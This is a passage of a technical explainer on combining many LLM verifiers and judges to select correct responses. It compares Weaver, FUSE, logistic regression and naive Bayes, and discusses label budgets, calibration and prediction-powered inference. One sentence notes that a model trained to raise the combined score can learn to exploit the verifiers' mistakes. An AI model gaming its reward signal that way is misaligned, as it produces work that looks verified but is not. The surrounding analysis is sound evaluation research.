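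The MATH500 results fit this account, with Weaver at 74.8%, FUSE at 83.9% and logistic regression at 88.0%. But Weaver did best on GPQA, where the same reward models scored the responses, so dependence cannot be the whole explanation.

On GPQA, the number of correct responses per question may matter more. The 8B model was right less than 20% of the time on about half of the GPQA questions, compared with about a quarter of the MATH500 problems. FUSE fits each question separately, and these fits are unreliable when so few responses are correct, which may have hurt its results. Weaver instead pools all the questions and gets the class balance from labels.

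### How much of the possible gain did the methods achieve?

With the 70B model, Pass@1 averaged 63.1% over the five benchmarks and Pass@100, the upper limit, averaged 88.6%. FUSE's 81.9% closed about 74% of the gap between them. With the 8B model, Pass@1 averaged 43.4% and Pass@100 averaged 96.9%, and FUSE closed only about 39% of the gap.

This is partly because the 8B model gave only a few correct responses to many of its questions, and some of those responses were lucky guesses. The 70B model also had better verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say their best result used verifiers of 70B or smaller, but Lee and colleagues list a Llama model with 405 billion parameters among the verifiers in the same data. A judge much larger than the generator may be able to answer questions that the generator usually gets wrong.

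This could explain why the results on MMLU Pro are so close to the limit. At least one of the 70B model's 100 responses was correct for 92.0% of the questions. Logistic regression picked a correct response for 91.8%, and FUSE and naive Bayes each did so for 91.4%. A better method could improve on these results only slightly, so MMLU Pro with the 70B model is a poor test of which method is best.

### Newer models and harder questions

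Both Llama models date from 2024. Even in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results, a single response from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was about as accurate as the one Weaver selected from 100 responses by the 70B model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks no longer match the reasoning ability of recent models, so they ran two further tests, each with 50 responses per question.

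One comparison used the 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with responses from Gemini 3 Pro Preview and scores from seven verifiers. The other used the 123 Olympiad problems, with responses from a 30B Qwen model and scores from nine open models. The table gives selection accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Humanity's Last Exam | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random response (Pass@1) | 52.1 | 53.3 |
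| Verifier with the highest balanced accuracy | 53.5 | 59.7 |
| Naive ensemble | 51.4 | 63.8 |
| Weaver | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| Logistic regression | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| FUSE | 54.3 | 63.8 |
| Standard error of one figure | 2.0 | 4.3 |

FUSE did best on Humanity's Last Exam, but it beat logistic regression by only 0.9 points, or about six questions. It beat the naive ensemble by about 19 questions. That lead would be more than twice the typical chance difference only if one method was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 90 of the 649 questions.

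All the methods also scored close to random choice. Lee and colleagues excluded questions that Gemini never answered correctly, so a perfect selection rule would score at or near 100%. FUSE closed less than 5% of the gap between Pass@1 and that score. Better weights can't improve selection much because these verifiers provide so little information about correctness.

The verifiers differ in quality, so learning how to weight them could help a little. Logistic regression had labels for about 32 questions and only eight numbers to fit, so it could plausibly have learned to give less weight to the two weaker open models. FUSE may have done the same from patterns in the scores. However, Weaver also learns weights and did no better than the naive ensemble, and the differences between methods are too small to support a detailed explanation.

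Missing scores may have made the naive ensemble look worse. About 8.6% of the verifier scores were missing because of failed requests, refusals or length limits, and Lee and colleagues replaced each with a zero, the score for a completely wrong response. If the failures were random, nearly half of the responses would have at least one false zero among their seven scores. A developer could avoid these false zeros by averaging only the scores that exist.

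The verifiers are so similar on the Olympiad problems that equal weights are close to the best choice, and logistic regression and naive Bayes had labels for only six problems. Even so, FUSE and the naive ensemble beat Weaver by only about two problems and naive Bayes by about six. With a standard error of 4.3 points, or about five problems, this test is too imprecise to rank the methods.

### How large is Weaver's lead over a plain average?

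Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver improves on an unweighted average of verifier scores by 17.1%. In their main results for the 70B model, Weaver averages 87.7% over four benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for the naive ensemble.

This naive ensemble uses only the ten reward models with the highest scores on the ranking site RewardBench and no LM judges, so it is not an average of Weaver's verifiers. Overall, it was barely better than returning the first response, which was correct 68.4% of the time, and it was worse on two of the four benchmarks.

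Another table in the same paper compares Weaver with an average of all the verifiers.

| Benchmark | Average of all verifiers | Weaver | Weaver's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.4% | 93.4% | 1.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.2% | 73.2% | 7.0 points |
| MMLU College | 95.1% | 94.9% | −0.2 points |
| MMLU Pro | 87.4% | 90.2% | 2.8 points |
| Average | 85.3% | 87.9% | 2.7 points |

Weaver leads the ten reward models by nearly 19 points in these figures. About 16 of those points come from using more and different verifiers, and fewer than three come from weighting them. Elsewhere, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report leads of 2.4 to 10.1 points over naive ensembles of the same verifiers, but this range excludes the small loss on MMLU College. In Lee and colleagues' figures, the lead is about 3.2 points excluding GPQA Diamond, so three points is a reasonable estimate for this collection of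 verifiers.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested two other ways of scaling up verification. One counts approvals from judges that each check a different aspect of a response, and the other has a model check its own responses in detail. Both did slightly worse than majority vote on average. But the comparison may understate what the first method can do, because its developers used Google's Gemini models as judges and this test used Llama 3.3 70B.

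### Corrections to Weaver's results

When Lee and colleagues ran Weaver's released code, they found several typing errors in the original results and used corrected figures in their own comparison. Two large corrections lower Weaver's accuracy from about 72% to 66.4% on GPQA with the 70B model, and from 80.0% to 74.8% on MATH500 with the 8B model.

Other results in the original paper support the lower figures. One of its other tables also gives 66.4% for GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted curves of Weaver's accuracy against the number of responses, and these level off at 67.3% on GPQA Diamond for the 70B model and 74.4% on MATH500 for the 8B model.

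Correcting the GPQA score to 66.4% lowers Weaver's average from the published 87.7% to 86.2%. This moves Weaver from one point above o3-mini's 86.7% to half a point below it. According to the paper's text, Weaver comes within 0.5% of o3-mini, which matches the corrected average better than the published one.

The two systems may not have answered the same GPQA questions. The original table labels the column GPQA Diamond, but its Pass@1, majority-vote and Pass@100 figures match those Lee and colleagues report for the full GPQA set. Weaver probably brought an older model roughly level with o3-mini, but it used 100 responses and up to 3,300 verifier scores per question.

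### Did FUSE win 27 of 40 comparisons?

Lee and colleagues write that FUSE won 27 of 40 comparisons with supervised baselines. Across ten combinations of model and benchmark, 40 comparisons would mean four baselines, but only three methods used the labelled 5% of questions. The fourth appears to be the verifier with the highest balanced accuracy, which a developer could identify only by labelling everything.

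Even with this fourth baseline included, a count of the published accuracies gives FUSE a slightly different total of 28 wins, 11 losses and one tie. Against only the three methods that a developer could use, FUSE has 19 wins, 10 losses and one tie.

| Baseline | FUSE wins | FUSE losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
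| Verifier with the highest balanced accuracy | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Most of FUSE's advantage therefore comes from comparisons with the two weaker baselines. Its record against Weaver is even, and four of its six wins over logistic regression are with the 8B model. These counts treat a win of 0.3 points the same as one of nine points, and they count the GPQA Diamond questions twice.

The verifier with the highest balanced accuracy is not always the best at selecting responses. On MATH500 with the 70B model, that verifier scored 87.2% and FUSE scored 92.8%, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a single reward model that scored 94.4%. An average of the five most accurate reward models reached 95.4%. Choosing these verifiers required the true labels, so the comparison with FUSE is not fair, but the results do suggest that a developer who can label some mathematics problems should test whether one or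 a few reward models are enough.

FUSE matches Weaver without any labels, which is its most impressive result. Labels may still be useful, because logistic regression, which uses them, beat FUSE on MATH500 with both models. Lee and colleagues also did not report tuning logistic regression's penalty, so a developer who tunes it might get better results from the same labels.

### A test with about ten labels

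Weaver has also been tested outside question answering. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) used it to check room and poster designs against written descriptions, such as a music room with chairs in a semicircle. A user labels about ten designs as good or bad. GPT-5.4 then writes short programs that check properties such as whether two objects overlap or a chair faces a table. Each program approves the design, rejects it or abstains.

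Zhang and colleagues compared Weaver with three simpler ways to combine the programs: majority vote, logistic regression, and using only the program that did best on the labelled designs. Weaver generally did best. All four methods beat LM judges that evaluated the designs directly, with F1 scores up to seven times as high.

Weaver's advantage over logistic regression makes sense with so few labels. Each label here is for a separate design, so ten labels give only ten examples, whereas Lee and colleagues' tests had thousands of labelled responses. Most of the designs were also bad. If only a fifth were good, ten labels would include about two good ones, far too few to fit a weight for each program. Weaver can also learn from how the programs vote on unlabelled designs.

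However, Weaver failed in this setting when it used only its usual filter, which is based on approval rates. Zhang and colleagues had to add a stronger filter based on the labels. It keeps a program if its approvals or its rejections are very reliable, or if its precision (the share of approved designs that are good) and recall (the share of good designs that the program approves) are balanced. They particularly wanted to remove programs that reject good designs, because Weaver had trouble with those.

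This version therefore relied more on the labels than the original Weaver did. GPT-5.4 had access to the labelled designs when it wrote the programs, and the filter then used them to choose which programs to keep. The result supports weighting verifiers by agreement after using labels to remove the worst ones, but not relying on agreement alone.

Dependence is a particular risk here because one model, GPT-5.4, wrote all the programs. To make them more varied, Zhang and colleagues had it write a separate plan for each program and used settings that add randomness to its output. This can produce programs that check different things, but it won't help if GPT-5.4 misreads the description the same way every time.

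The layout results also measure individual verdicts, not selection accuracy. A method that rejects too many good designs would have a low F1 score but could still rank a good design first.

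## How many labels are enough, and what should be labelled?

The number of labelled queries usually matters more than the number of labelled responses. Labels on five MATH500 problems can cover 500 responses, but logistic regression fitted to five problems did worse than taking the model's first attempt. With labels on 25 problems, it beat a plain average of the verifiers. The choice of queries matters too, because a method fitted to labels from one kind of question can perform poorly on another.

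### What counts as a label?

A label is the verdict on one response, but papers usually give the size of a labelled set as a share of queries. Lee and colleagues labelled 5% of MATH500, which is 25 problems, or 2,500 labels at 100 responses per problem. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe Weaver's labelled 1% both as 5 to 10 "query-answer pairs" and as 5 to 10 labelled queries. That is 5 to 10 labels if a pair means one response with its verdict, but it can be 500 to 1,000 if a pair means a question with its reference answer, because a program can then label each response by comparing it with that answer.

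Neither count says how much the labels can teach.

### How much is another response to the same query worth?

A model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again, so the first label on a problem partly predicts the second. The intraclass correlation *r* measures how strongly. It is the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same query:

*r* = variance of the share correct across queries / (*p*(1 − *p*))

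Here *p* is the class balance. *r* is 0 when every query has the same share of correct responses, and 1 when the model always solves some queries and never solves the others.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues sort the MATH500 problems into ten groups by how often the 70B model solved them. If we use the midpoint of each group as the solve rate for its problems, the variance of the solve rates is 0.091 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.182, so *r* is about 0.5. The true value may be nearer 0.6, because the model probably solved most problems in the top group more than 95% of the time.

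Now suppose the developer labels *K* responses to each query. The variance of their average label is:

*p*(1 − *p*) / *K* × (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

Without the last factor, this would be the variance for *K* independent labels. The factor appears because each label is correlated with the *K* − 1 others on the same query. The effective number of labels is the total divided by this factor, and it is the number of independent labels that would be equally informative about the class balance. With *K* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, the factor is 50.5, so 2,500 labels are as informative as about 50 independent labels.

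As *K* grows, the effective number of labels per query approaches 1/*r*. When *r* is 0.5, labelling any number of responses to one query gives the equivalent of at most two independent labels.

| Queries | Responses labelled per query | Total labels | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 45 |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 455 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 833 |

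With 25 queries, labelling ten responses to each provides about nine tenths of the information that labelling 100 to each would. The 2,500 labels in the second case would provide almost 17 times as much information if they were spread over 500 queries.

These figures apply to the class balance. A verifier's false positive rate has its own *r*, which depends on how often the verifier makes the same mistake on several responses to one query. The formula also understates how much labels help in estimating the weights, because the weights only need to separate correct from incorrect responses within a query, and a query with both kinds provides many such comparisons. This is probably why logistic regression could fit 34 parameters well from labels with an effective number of only 50.

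The formula does not apply when a developer cares about only one query. Zhang and colleagues built a separate set of verifiers for each description of a room or poster, and the roughly ten labelled designs were all made for that description. Each label therefore counts in full, because the results do not need to generalize to other queries.

### Many queries or many responses?

The best split between more questions and more responses per question depends on what the expert spends time on. When a program can label responses using a reference answer, labelling extra responses takes almost no effort, so the developer should label all of them and spend the expert's time on more questions.

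For proofs, the expert must understand the problem and then read each response. If these take *c*₁ and *c*₂ minutes respectively, the number of responses per query that gives the best estimate of the class balance for a fixed amount of time is:

*K* = √((*c*₁ / *c*₂) × (1 − *r*) / *r*)

Suppose a problem takes 30 minutes to understand, each response takes 5 minutes to read, and *r* is 0.5. Then *K* is √6, or about 2.4. In ten hours, the expert could label two responses to each of 15 problems, which would be as informative as 20 independent labels. If the expert labelled ten responses per problem, they would get through seven or eight problems, and the labels would be as informative as about 14 independent ones.

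A developer who wants to fit weights should label at least two responses per query, even if the formula gives a smaller number. With only one labelled response per query, the developer cannot tell which verifiers score a correct response above an incorrect one for the same query.

### Fitting weights with labels on 1% of queries

Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted logistic regression and naive Bayes using labels for only 1% of the queries. The table compares their selection accuracy with that of two methods that need no labels.

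| Benchmark | First response | Average of all verifiers | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 92.4% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 66.2% | 55.9% | 47.2% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 87.4% | 72.1% | 60.2% |

Logistic regression and naive Bayes both did worse than the plain average on every benchmark, by 10 to 27 points. On MATH500, both also did worse than taking the first response. With labels on 20% of the GPQA Diamond questions, logistic regression rose to 69.8%, above the plain average, but naive Bayes reached only 57.6%.

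The MATH500 result is worse than choosing responses at random, which would be right about 78% of the time, so the fitted weights must have favoured incorrect responses on some problems. This is probably because five problems offer very few comparisons between correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. The 70B model nearly always solves or nearly always fails most MATH500 problems, and only 32% have a good mixture of correct and incorrect responses. A random set of five includes one or two of these on average and has a 15% chance of including none.

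Suppose the labelled set has five problems, and the model nearly always solves the four about algebra and nearly always fails the one about geometry. Logistic regression will then mostly learn to distinguish algebra responses from geometry responses. A reward model that scores all algebra responses highly will get a large weight, and a good verifier that tends to score geometry responses too highly may get a negative one.

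Accuracy was much higher with five times as many labelled problems. With labels on 5% of the queries, Lee and colleagues' logistic regression scored 96.2% on MATH500, close to the 97.2% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report with every response labelled. The two papers may have fitted the method differently, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the labels. But 25 problems would include about eight with a good mixture of responses, a much better basis for choosing weights.

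A developer with very few labels could also penalise differences between the weights instead of their sizes. This would keep the method close to the naive ensemble until the labels provided enough evidence for unequal weights. The usual penalty shrinks each weight towards zero, which does little to keep the weights similar.

### How many labels does Weaver need?

Weaver needs fewer labels because it does not use them to fit weights, but its accuracy still depends on them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with a default threshold of 0.5 and with labelled sets of different sizes, again using responses from the 70B model.

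| Setting | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 88.1% | 52.0% | 92.4% | 83.5% | 79.0% |
| 1% of queries labelled | 90.4% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| 5%, 20% or 100% labelled | 92.4% | 72.7% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Weaver's accuracy on the four benchmarks averages 83.9% with 1% of the queries labelled and 87.3% with 5% labelled. An average of all the verifiers scores 85.3% on the same benchmarks, so by these figures Weaver needed labels on more than 1% of the queries to beat it. Most of the gain from labels comes from GPQA Diamond. On MMLU College, labelling 1% of the questions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

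Another table in the same paper instead shows Weaver at 87.5% with a labelled set of only 1%, and no improvement from labelling more. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that 5 to 10 labelled queries improve accuracy by 8.4%, which fits this second table but not the first.

Judging by their captions, the two tables may be compatible, because the first is about labels for estimating the class balance and the second is about labels for choosing the threshold. A rough threshold may be easy to find, since Weaver chooses among a few settings and can test each on hundreds of responses. The class balance is harder to estimate because it varies so much between queries. Labelling 25 MATH500 problems instead of five reduces the typical error in the estimate only from 14 to 6 percentage points.

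An error in the class balance often leaves the choice of response unchanged, but it can make Weaver keep the wrong verifiers. If the few labelled GPQA questions happen to be hard and Weaver estimates that fewer than 20% of responses are correct, it will no longer drop verifiers that reject nearly everything. Weaver scored 52.0% on GPQA Diamond both with the default threshold and when it dropped no verifiers, so the choice of verifiers seems to matter a great deal there.

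This explanation is uncertain because the first table mixes the two uses of labels by including a row for the default threshold. Neither table shows how much the results depend on which queries are labelled. For a new set of questions, 25 labelled queries would be a safer starting point than five.

### Labels from the wrong task

Saad-Falcon and colleagues took Weaver's labelled queries from the test set. This probably inflates Weaver's accuracy very little, since the accuracy is the same whether they label 5% of the queries or all of them. But it also ensures that the labelled queries match the rest in subject, difficulty and format, and that the same model answered them all. A developer who labels some queries today and applies the resulting weights to next month's queries has no such guarantee.

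Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the labelled questions do not closely match the rest, using their mixture of 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In one setting, they gave Weaver labels for five questions from each benchmark. In the other, they gave it labels for 25 GPQA questions and none from the other four benchmarks. The table gives selection accuracy on the remaining 475 questions.

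| Model | Source of labels | Naive ensemble | Weaver | FUSE | Weaver's lead over naive ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | All five benchmarks | 63.0% | 60.1% | 64.4% | −2.9 points |
| 8B | GPQA only | 64.2% | 58.4% | 65.2% | −5.8 points |
| 70B | All five benchmarks | 79.4% | 78.3% | 81.8% | −1.1 points |
| 70B | GPQA only | 80.8% | 79.6% | 82.4% | −1.2 points |

The naive ensemble and FUSE use no labels, but their accuracy still rises in the GPQA-only setting because the test set no longer includes 25 hard GPQA questions. It is therefore only fair to compare methods within a row.

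With the 8B model, using labels from GPQA alone doubled Weaver's deficit against the naive ensemble, from about 14 questions to about 28. Lee and colleagues emphasise that FUSE's lead over Weaver grew from 4.3 to 6.8 points. But with the 70B model, that lead shrank from 3.5 to 2.8 points, and Weaver's deficit barely changed. The evidence that mismatched labels hurt Weaver therefore comes from one model and a difference of about 14 questions.

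Only the 8B model's results got worse, and thresholds are a more likely cause than a wrong class balance. The 8B model's verifiers are mostly reward models, whose scores need a threshold, and one that suits GPQA may be too strict for easier questions. Many of the 70B model's verifiers are LM judges, which already answer yes or no. A wrong class balance should have lowered the 70B model's results more, because GPQA understates that model's class balance on the mixture by about 22 points, compared with about 13 for the 8B model.

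Weaver also lost to the naive ensemble when it was fitted once on labels from all five benchmarks, although it had won by about four points on average when fitted to each benchmark separately. A representative labelled set is not enough if one class balance and one threshold per verifier must apply to very different questions. The 8B model's Pass@1, for example, ranged from 28% on GPQA to 64% on MMLU. A developer could divide the queries by subject and fit each group separately, but 25 labelled queries split evenly across five subjects would leave only five for each fit.

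Lee and colleagues did not report logistic regression or naive Bayes in this experiment. Both get their weights entirely from labels, so mismatched labels could harm them more than they harm Weaver.

Labels can also go out of date when the developer changes the model that writes the responses, because the verifiers' error rates may change with it. Reference answers remain useful because a program can use them to label the new model's responses. An expert's verdict on a proof or essay applies only to that text.

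### Which queries should a developer label?

A random sample of queries is best for estimating the class balance. For fitting weights, the developer should favour queries with both correct and incorrect responses, but has to identify them before knowing any labels.

The number of different final answers to a query can help in choosing what to label. For the 70B model, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the rank correlation between this number and the ratio of correct to incorrect responses was −0.84 on MATH500 and −0.86 on MMLU College, so queries with many different answers tended to have fewer correct responses. A problem on which all 100 responses agree is probably easy, and labelling it would add little information for setting the weights. A problem with two or three competing answers is better to label, because one of them may be correct.

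On GPQA, the correlation was only −0.09. For 37% of these questions, fewer than one in ten of the 70B model's responses were correct, and the model may often have repeated the same wrong answer. If so, agreement between responses reveals little about whether they are correct. It would still be worth labelling some of these questions, because a wrong answer that every response shares and every verifier approves cannot be detected without labels.

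Labelling some kinds of query more often than others makes the labelled set unrepresentative, but the developer can correct for this if they know each query's chance of being chosen. Suppose the developer labels half of the queries with competing answers and a tenth of the others. Each labelled query represents two queries in the first group and ten in the second, so those in the second group should get five times the weight when the developer estimates the class balance. Without this correction, the developer would underestimate how accurate the responses are.

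Labels can be more useful when they come with reasons. In the layout study, users could add notes such as "the piano is not in the corner", which GPT-5.4 used when it wrote the verifiers. Such a note identifies what to check, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the rejection alone.

Labels can also improve existing verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 250 labelled responses from each benchmark to search for better LM-judge prompts. They spread the labels over half of the queries, which on MATH500 meant one response from each of 250 problems. The share of approved responses that were correct rose by 3.8% on average for the best judge, and by 9% on MATH500. Improving prompts may be a better use of labels than fitting weights when all the verifiers are similarly weak.

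Whatever the developer labels, mistakes in the reference answers can distort the weights. One wrong answer among 25 can mislabel up to 100 responses, and it will favour the verifiers that share the mistake. Lee and colleagues suggest using FUSE to look for errors in benchmark answers by flagging questions where its estimates contradict the answer key. An expert could recheck those questions before the developer fits the weights.

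### Using labels to choose a method

A developer can also use the labels to compare finished methods, such as the naive ensemble and FUSE, instead of using them for fitting. Choosing between two methods is simpler than fitting 34 numbers. But each labelled query provides only one comparison, no matter how many of its responses have labels, because each method picks one response per query.

Suppose method A picks a correct response and method B an incorrect one on 7% of queries, and the reverse happens on 3%. A is then four percentage points more accurate. With 25 labelled queries, A comes out ahead 62% of the time, the two tie 22% of the time and B comes out ahead 16% of the time. The developer would need about 250 labelled queries for A's expected lead to be twice its standard error.

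Larger differences take fewer labels to detect. With the 8B model on MATH500, logistic regression beat the naive ensemble by 12.8 points. If exactly one of the two methods was right on a fifth of the problems, about 45 labelled problems would be enough to detect this difference by the same standard.

The developer only needs to label the queries where the two methods pick different final answers. If they pick the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the query cannot affect the difference between them. In the four-point example, if the methods pick different answers on 15% of queries, the developer could run both on 250 queries and ask an expert to solve only the 38 or so where they differ. For proofs, the expert would read just the two selected responses to each query, and could skip queries where both methods chose the same response.

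Comparing many methods raises the risk of picking one that just got lucky. Suppose five methods are each right 80% of the time and their successes are unrelated. On 25 labelled queries, the best of them will score about 89% on average, but it will still be right only 80% of the time on new queries. Real methods use the same verifier scores and tend to succeed on the same queries, so the overestimate would be smaller. Trying several thresholds, penalties and sets of verifiers as well would increase it again.

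Zhang and colleagues warn of the same problem with relying on a single verifier program. The program that does best on a small labelled set may not be the best overall, and if it gets all the weight, no other program can correct its mistakes. Logistic regression's accuracy can also vary a lot depending on which examples are labelled.

Logistic regression looks more accurate than it is if the developer tests it on the labels used to fit it. Cross-validation that leaves out whole queries avoids this. The naive ensemble and FUSE need no labels for fitting, so the developer can test them on the whole labelled set. If the results are close, the naive ensemble is a sensible default, because it has no weights that a poor labelled set could distort. To measure the chosen method's accuracy, the developer needs labels on queries not used to choose it.

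## Can the combined score be used as a probability or a training signal?

A combined score that picks good responses can still be badly wrong as a probability. Selection depends only on the order of the scores within each query, but a developer who accepts or rejects individual responses needs accurate probabilities. A few labels can correct most of this error. Training a model to raise the score is riskier, because the model can learn to exploit the verifiers' mistakes.

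### Counting the same evidence twice

A score is calibrated if 80% of the responses to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose 40% of responses are correct, so the odds that a response is correct are 2 to 3. If a verifier's approval multiplies those odds by 5.6, as verifier C's did in the example with 20 labels, naive Bayes gives an approved response odds of 3.73 to 1, or a probability of 0.79.

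If we add an exact copy of this verifier, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 5.6 again. The odds rise to 20.9 and the probability to 0.95, although the copy adds no information. Approved responses still rank above rejected ones, so selection does not change. But a developer who publishes every response with a probability above 0.9 would now publish all the approved ones and expect 5% of them to be wrong, when 21% actually are.

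Weaver's scores can have this error because its last step is the naive Bayes formula. FUSE has a different problem. Its last step, as Lee and colleagues define it, is a regression whose weights are chosen using only the yes-or-no predictions they produce. Doubling every weight and the constant leaves those predictions unchanged but turns a probability of 0.79 into 0.93, so the fit does not determine how confident the scores should be.

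The probability also depends on the class balance, which does not affect ranking. If only 10% of responses were correct, the same approval from a single verifier would mean a 0.38 probability that the response is correct.

### Fitting a slope and an intercept

The simplest correction, called Platt scaling, is a logistic regression with the combined score as its only input:

corrected log-odds = *a* × original log-odds + *b*

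The slope *a* corrects overconfidence, and the intercept *b* moves all the probabilities up or down. In the example with the copied verifier, a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.20 bring the probability of 0.95 back to 0.79 and also correct the probability for rejected responses. If the class balance later falls from 40% to 10% and the verifier's error rates stay the same, only the intercept has to change, and it falls by 1.79.

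This correction estimates two numbers from the labels, compared with 34 for logistic regression on 33 verifiers. If the slope is positive, the correction doesn't change which response ranks first, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking. It also applies the same slope to every response. If some responses are approved by verifiers that are near-copies of each other and others by independent verifiers, the corrected probabilities will be too high for the responses approved by near-copies and too low for those approved by independent verifiers.

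The developer should fit the correction to the kind of response it will be used on. Suppose half the queries are easy, with 75% of responses correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct. The verifier has the same error rates on both. Among all approved responses, 78% come from easy queries and 79% are correct, so a probability of 0.79 looks calibrated. If the developer instead picks one approved response per query, easy and hard queries count equally, and the pick is correct on 94% of easy queries and 23% of hard ones, or 59% overall.

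A developer who wants probabilities for selected responses should therefore label selected responses, one per query. With 30 labelled queries, even the estimate of their average accuracy is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so the corrected probabilities will be rough. It may help to add an input that reflects difficulty, such as the share of a query's responses that the verifiers approve. In this example, that share would be 64% for easy queries and 18% for hard ones.

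### Is it better to calibrate every judge or drop the weak ones?

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* tested whether a developer with labels should keep only the most accurate judges or calibrate the whole panel. The judges chose the better of two responses on four benchmarks. Each of 100 random splits used half of the labelled pairs to set the judges' weights and the calibration, and the other half for testing. Each judge's weight came from its number of correct verdicts.

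The paper mainly used beta calibration, which fits three numbers instead of two so that it can correct high and low probabilities differently. The table gives the log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). Lower is better, and always giving a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

| Benchmark | Judges | Pairs | Five most accurate judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
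| JudgeBench | 38 | 350 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 2,985 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 1,865 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 419 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Without calibration, dropping judges looked better than keeping the full panel. On JudgeBench, the top five judges were right on 79.3% of pairs with a log loss of 0.589, while the full panel was right on 73.9% with a log loss of 1.224. After calibration, the full panel did better on all four benchmarks. The paper also reports that the loss fell sharply at about 30 labels. On JudgeBench, it fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30.

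These losses are suspiciously small. A log loss of 0.016 means that the right answer typically received a probability of about 98%, on pairs where the same panel had been wrong a quarter of the time. Beta calibration also raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%, which should not be possible because it uses only one number per pair and has no other information about which response is better. Most likely, nearly all the labels were the same, perhaps because the data always listed the better response first. Calibration could then reach almost perfect accuracy by predicting that label every time. The results for calibration with a slope and an intercept are also inconsistent, with a log loss of 0.012 on JudgeBench in one table and 1.230 in another.

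The paper's theoretical argument does not depend on these numbers. With unlimited labels, an extra judge cannot make the best possible probabilities worse, because the developer could always ignore it. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. With few labels, however, each extra judge adds a number to estimate, and the experiments do not reliably show how many labels are enough.

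### Correcting an estimate of a model's accuracy

Sometimes a developer only needs to know what share of responses are correct, for example to compare two models. A verifier can judge thousands of responses, but its approval rate is a biased estimate of that share. Judging more responses makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias. In Choi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 approved 84.4% of correct responses and 40.2% of incorrect ones. At those rates, if 60% of responses are correct, it will approve 66.7%.

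Prediction-powered inference uses a labelled sample to measure this bias and subtract it:

estimated accuracy = approval rate on unlabelled responses − (approval rate on labelled responses − share of labelled responses that are correct)

If the judge approves 68% of the labelled responses and 61% are correct, the bias is 7 points. Subtracting this from 66.7% gives an estimate of 59.7%. This requires no assumptions about the judge's errors, but the labelled responses must be a random sample of the ones the developer cares about.

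An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, instead uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates:

estimated accuracy = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes this approach. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two and prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller error in large samples. They also cover a tuned version:

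estimated accuracy = share of labelled responses that are correct + *λ* × (approval rate on unlabelled responses − approval rate on labelled responses)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The table applies their formulas to the GPT-5.5 example, with 200 independent labels and enough unlabelled responses to make the sampling error from the unlabelled set negligible.

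| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval rate, uncorrected | 6.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.7 points |
| Labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best *λ* (0.48) | 3.1 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate does badly because it divides by 0.442, the difference between the judge's two approval rates, which more than doubles any error in the numerator. The basic version of prediction-powered inference is no more precise than the labels alone, because this judge's mistakes add as much noise as its verdicts remove. Even with the best *λ*, the judge makes 200 labels only as useful as about 250.

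The gain depends on *ρ*², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. With the best *λ*, *n* labels give as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) labels would without the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and considers it too poor to use below 0.2. In this example, *ρ*² is 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and 0.43 for verifier C. With verifier C, 200 labels are therefore as useful as about 350 without it.

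The estimate of *λ* is noisy when there are few labels, so Arawjo adjusts it for this noise, and the accompanying software reports no results with fewer than 15 labels. Arawjo also warns against checking that a judge agrees well with people and then running statistical tests on its raw scores. In simulations, this produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

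A developer can apply the same correction to selection accuracy by using the combined score's probability for each selected response in place of a verdict. In the example with easy and hard queries, the average probability would be 79%, the labelled picks would show this to be about 20 points too high, and the corrected estimate would be about 59%. This corrects the average but doesn't change the individual probabilities.

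### Distilling the verifiers into one small model

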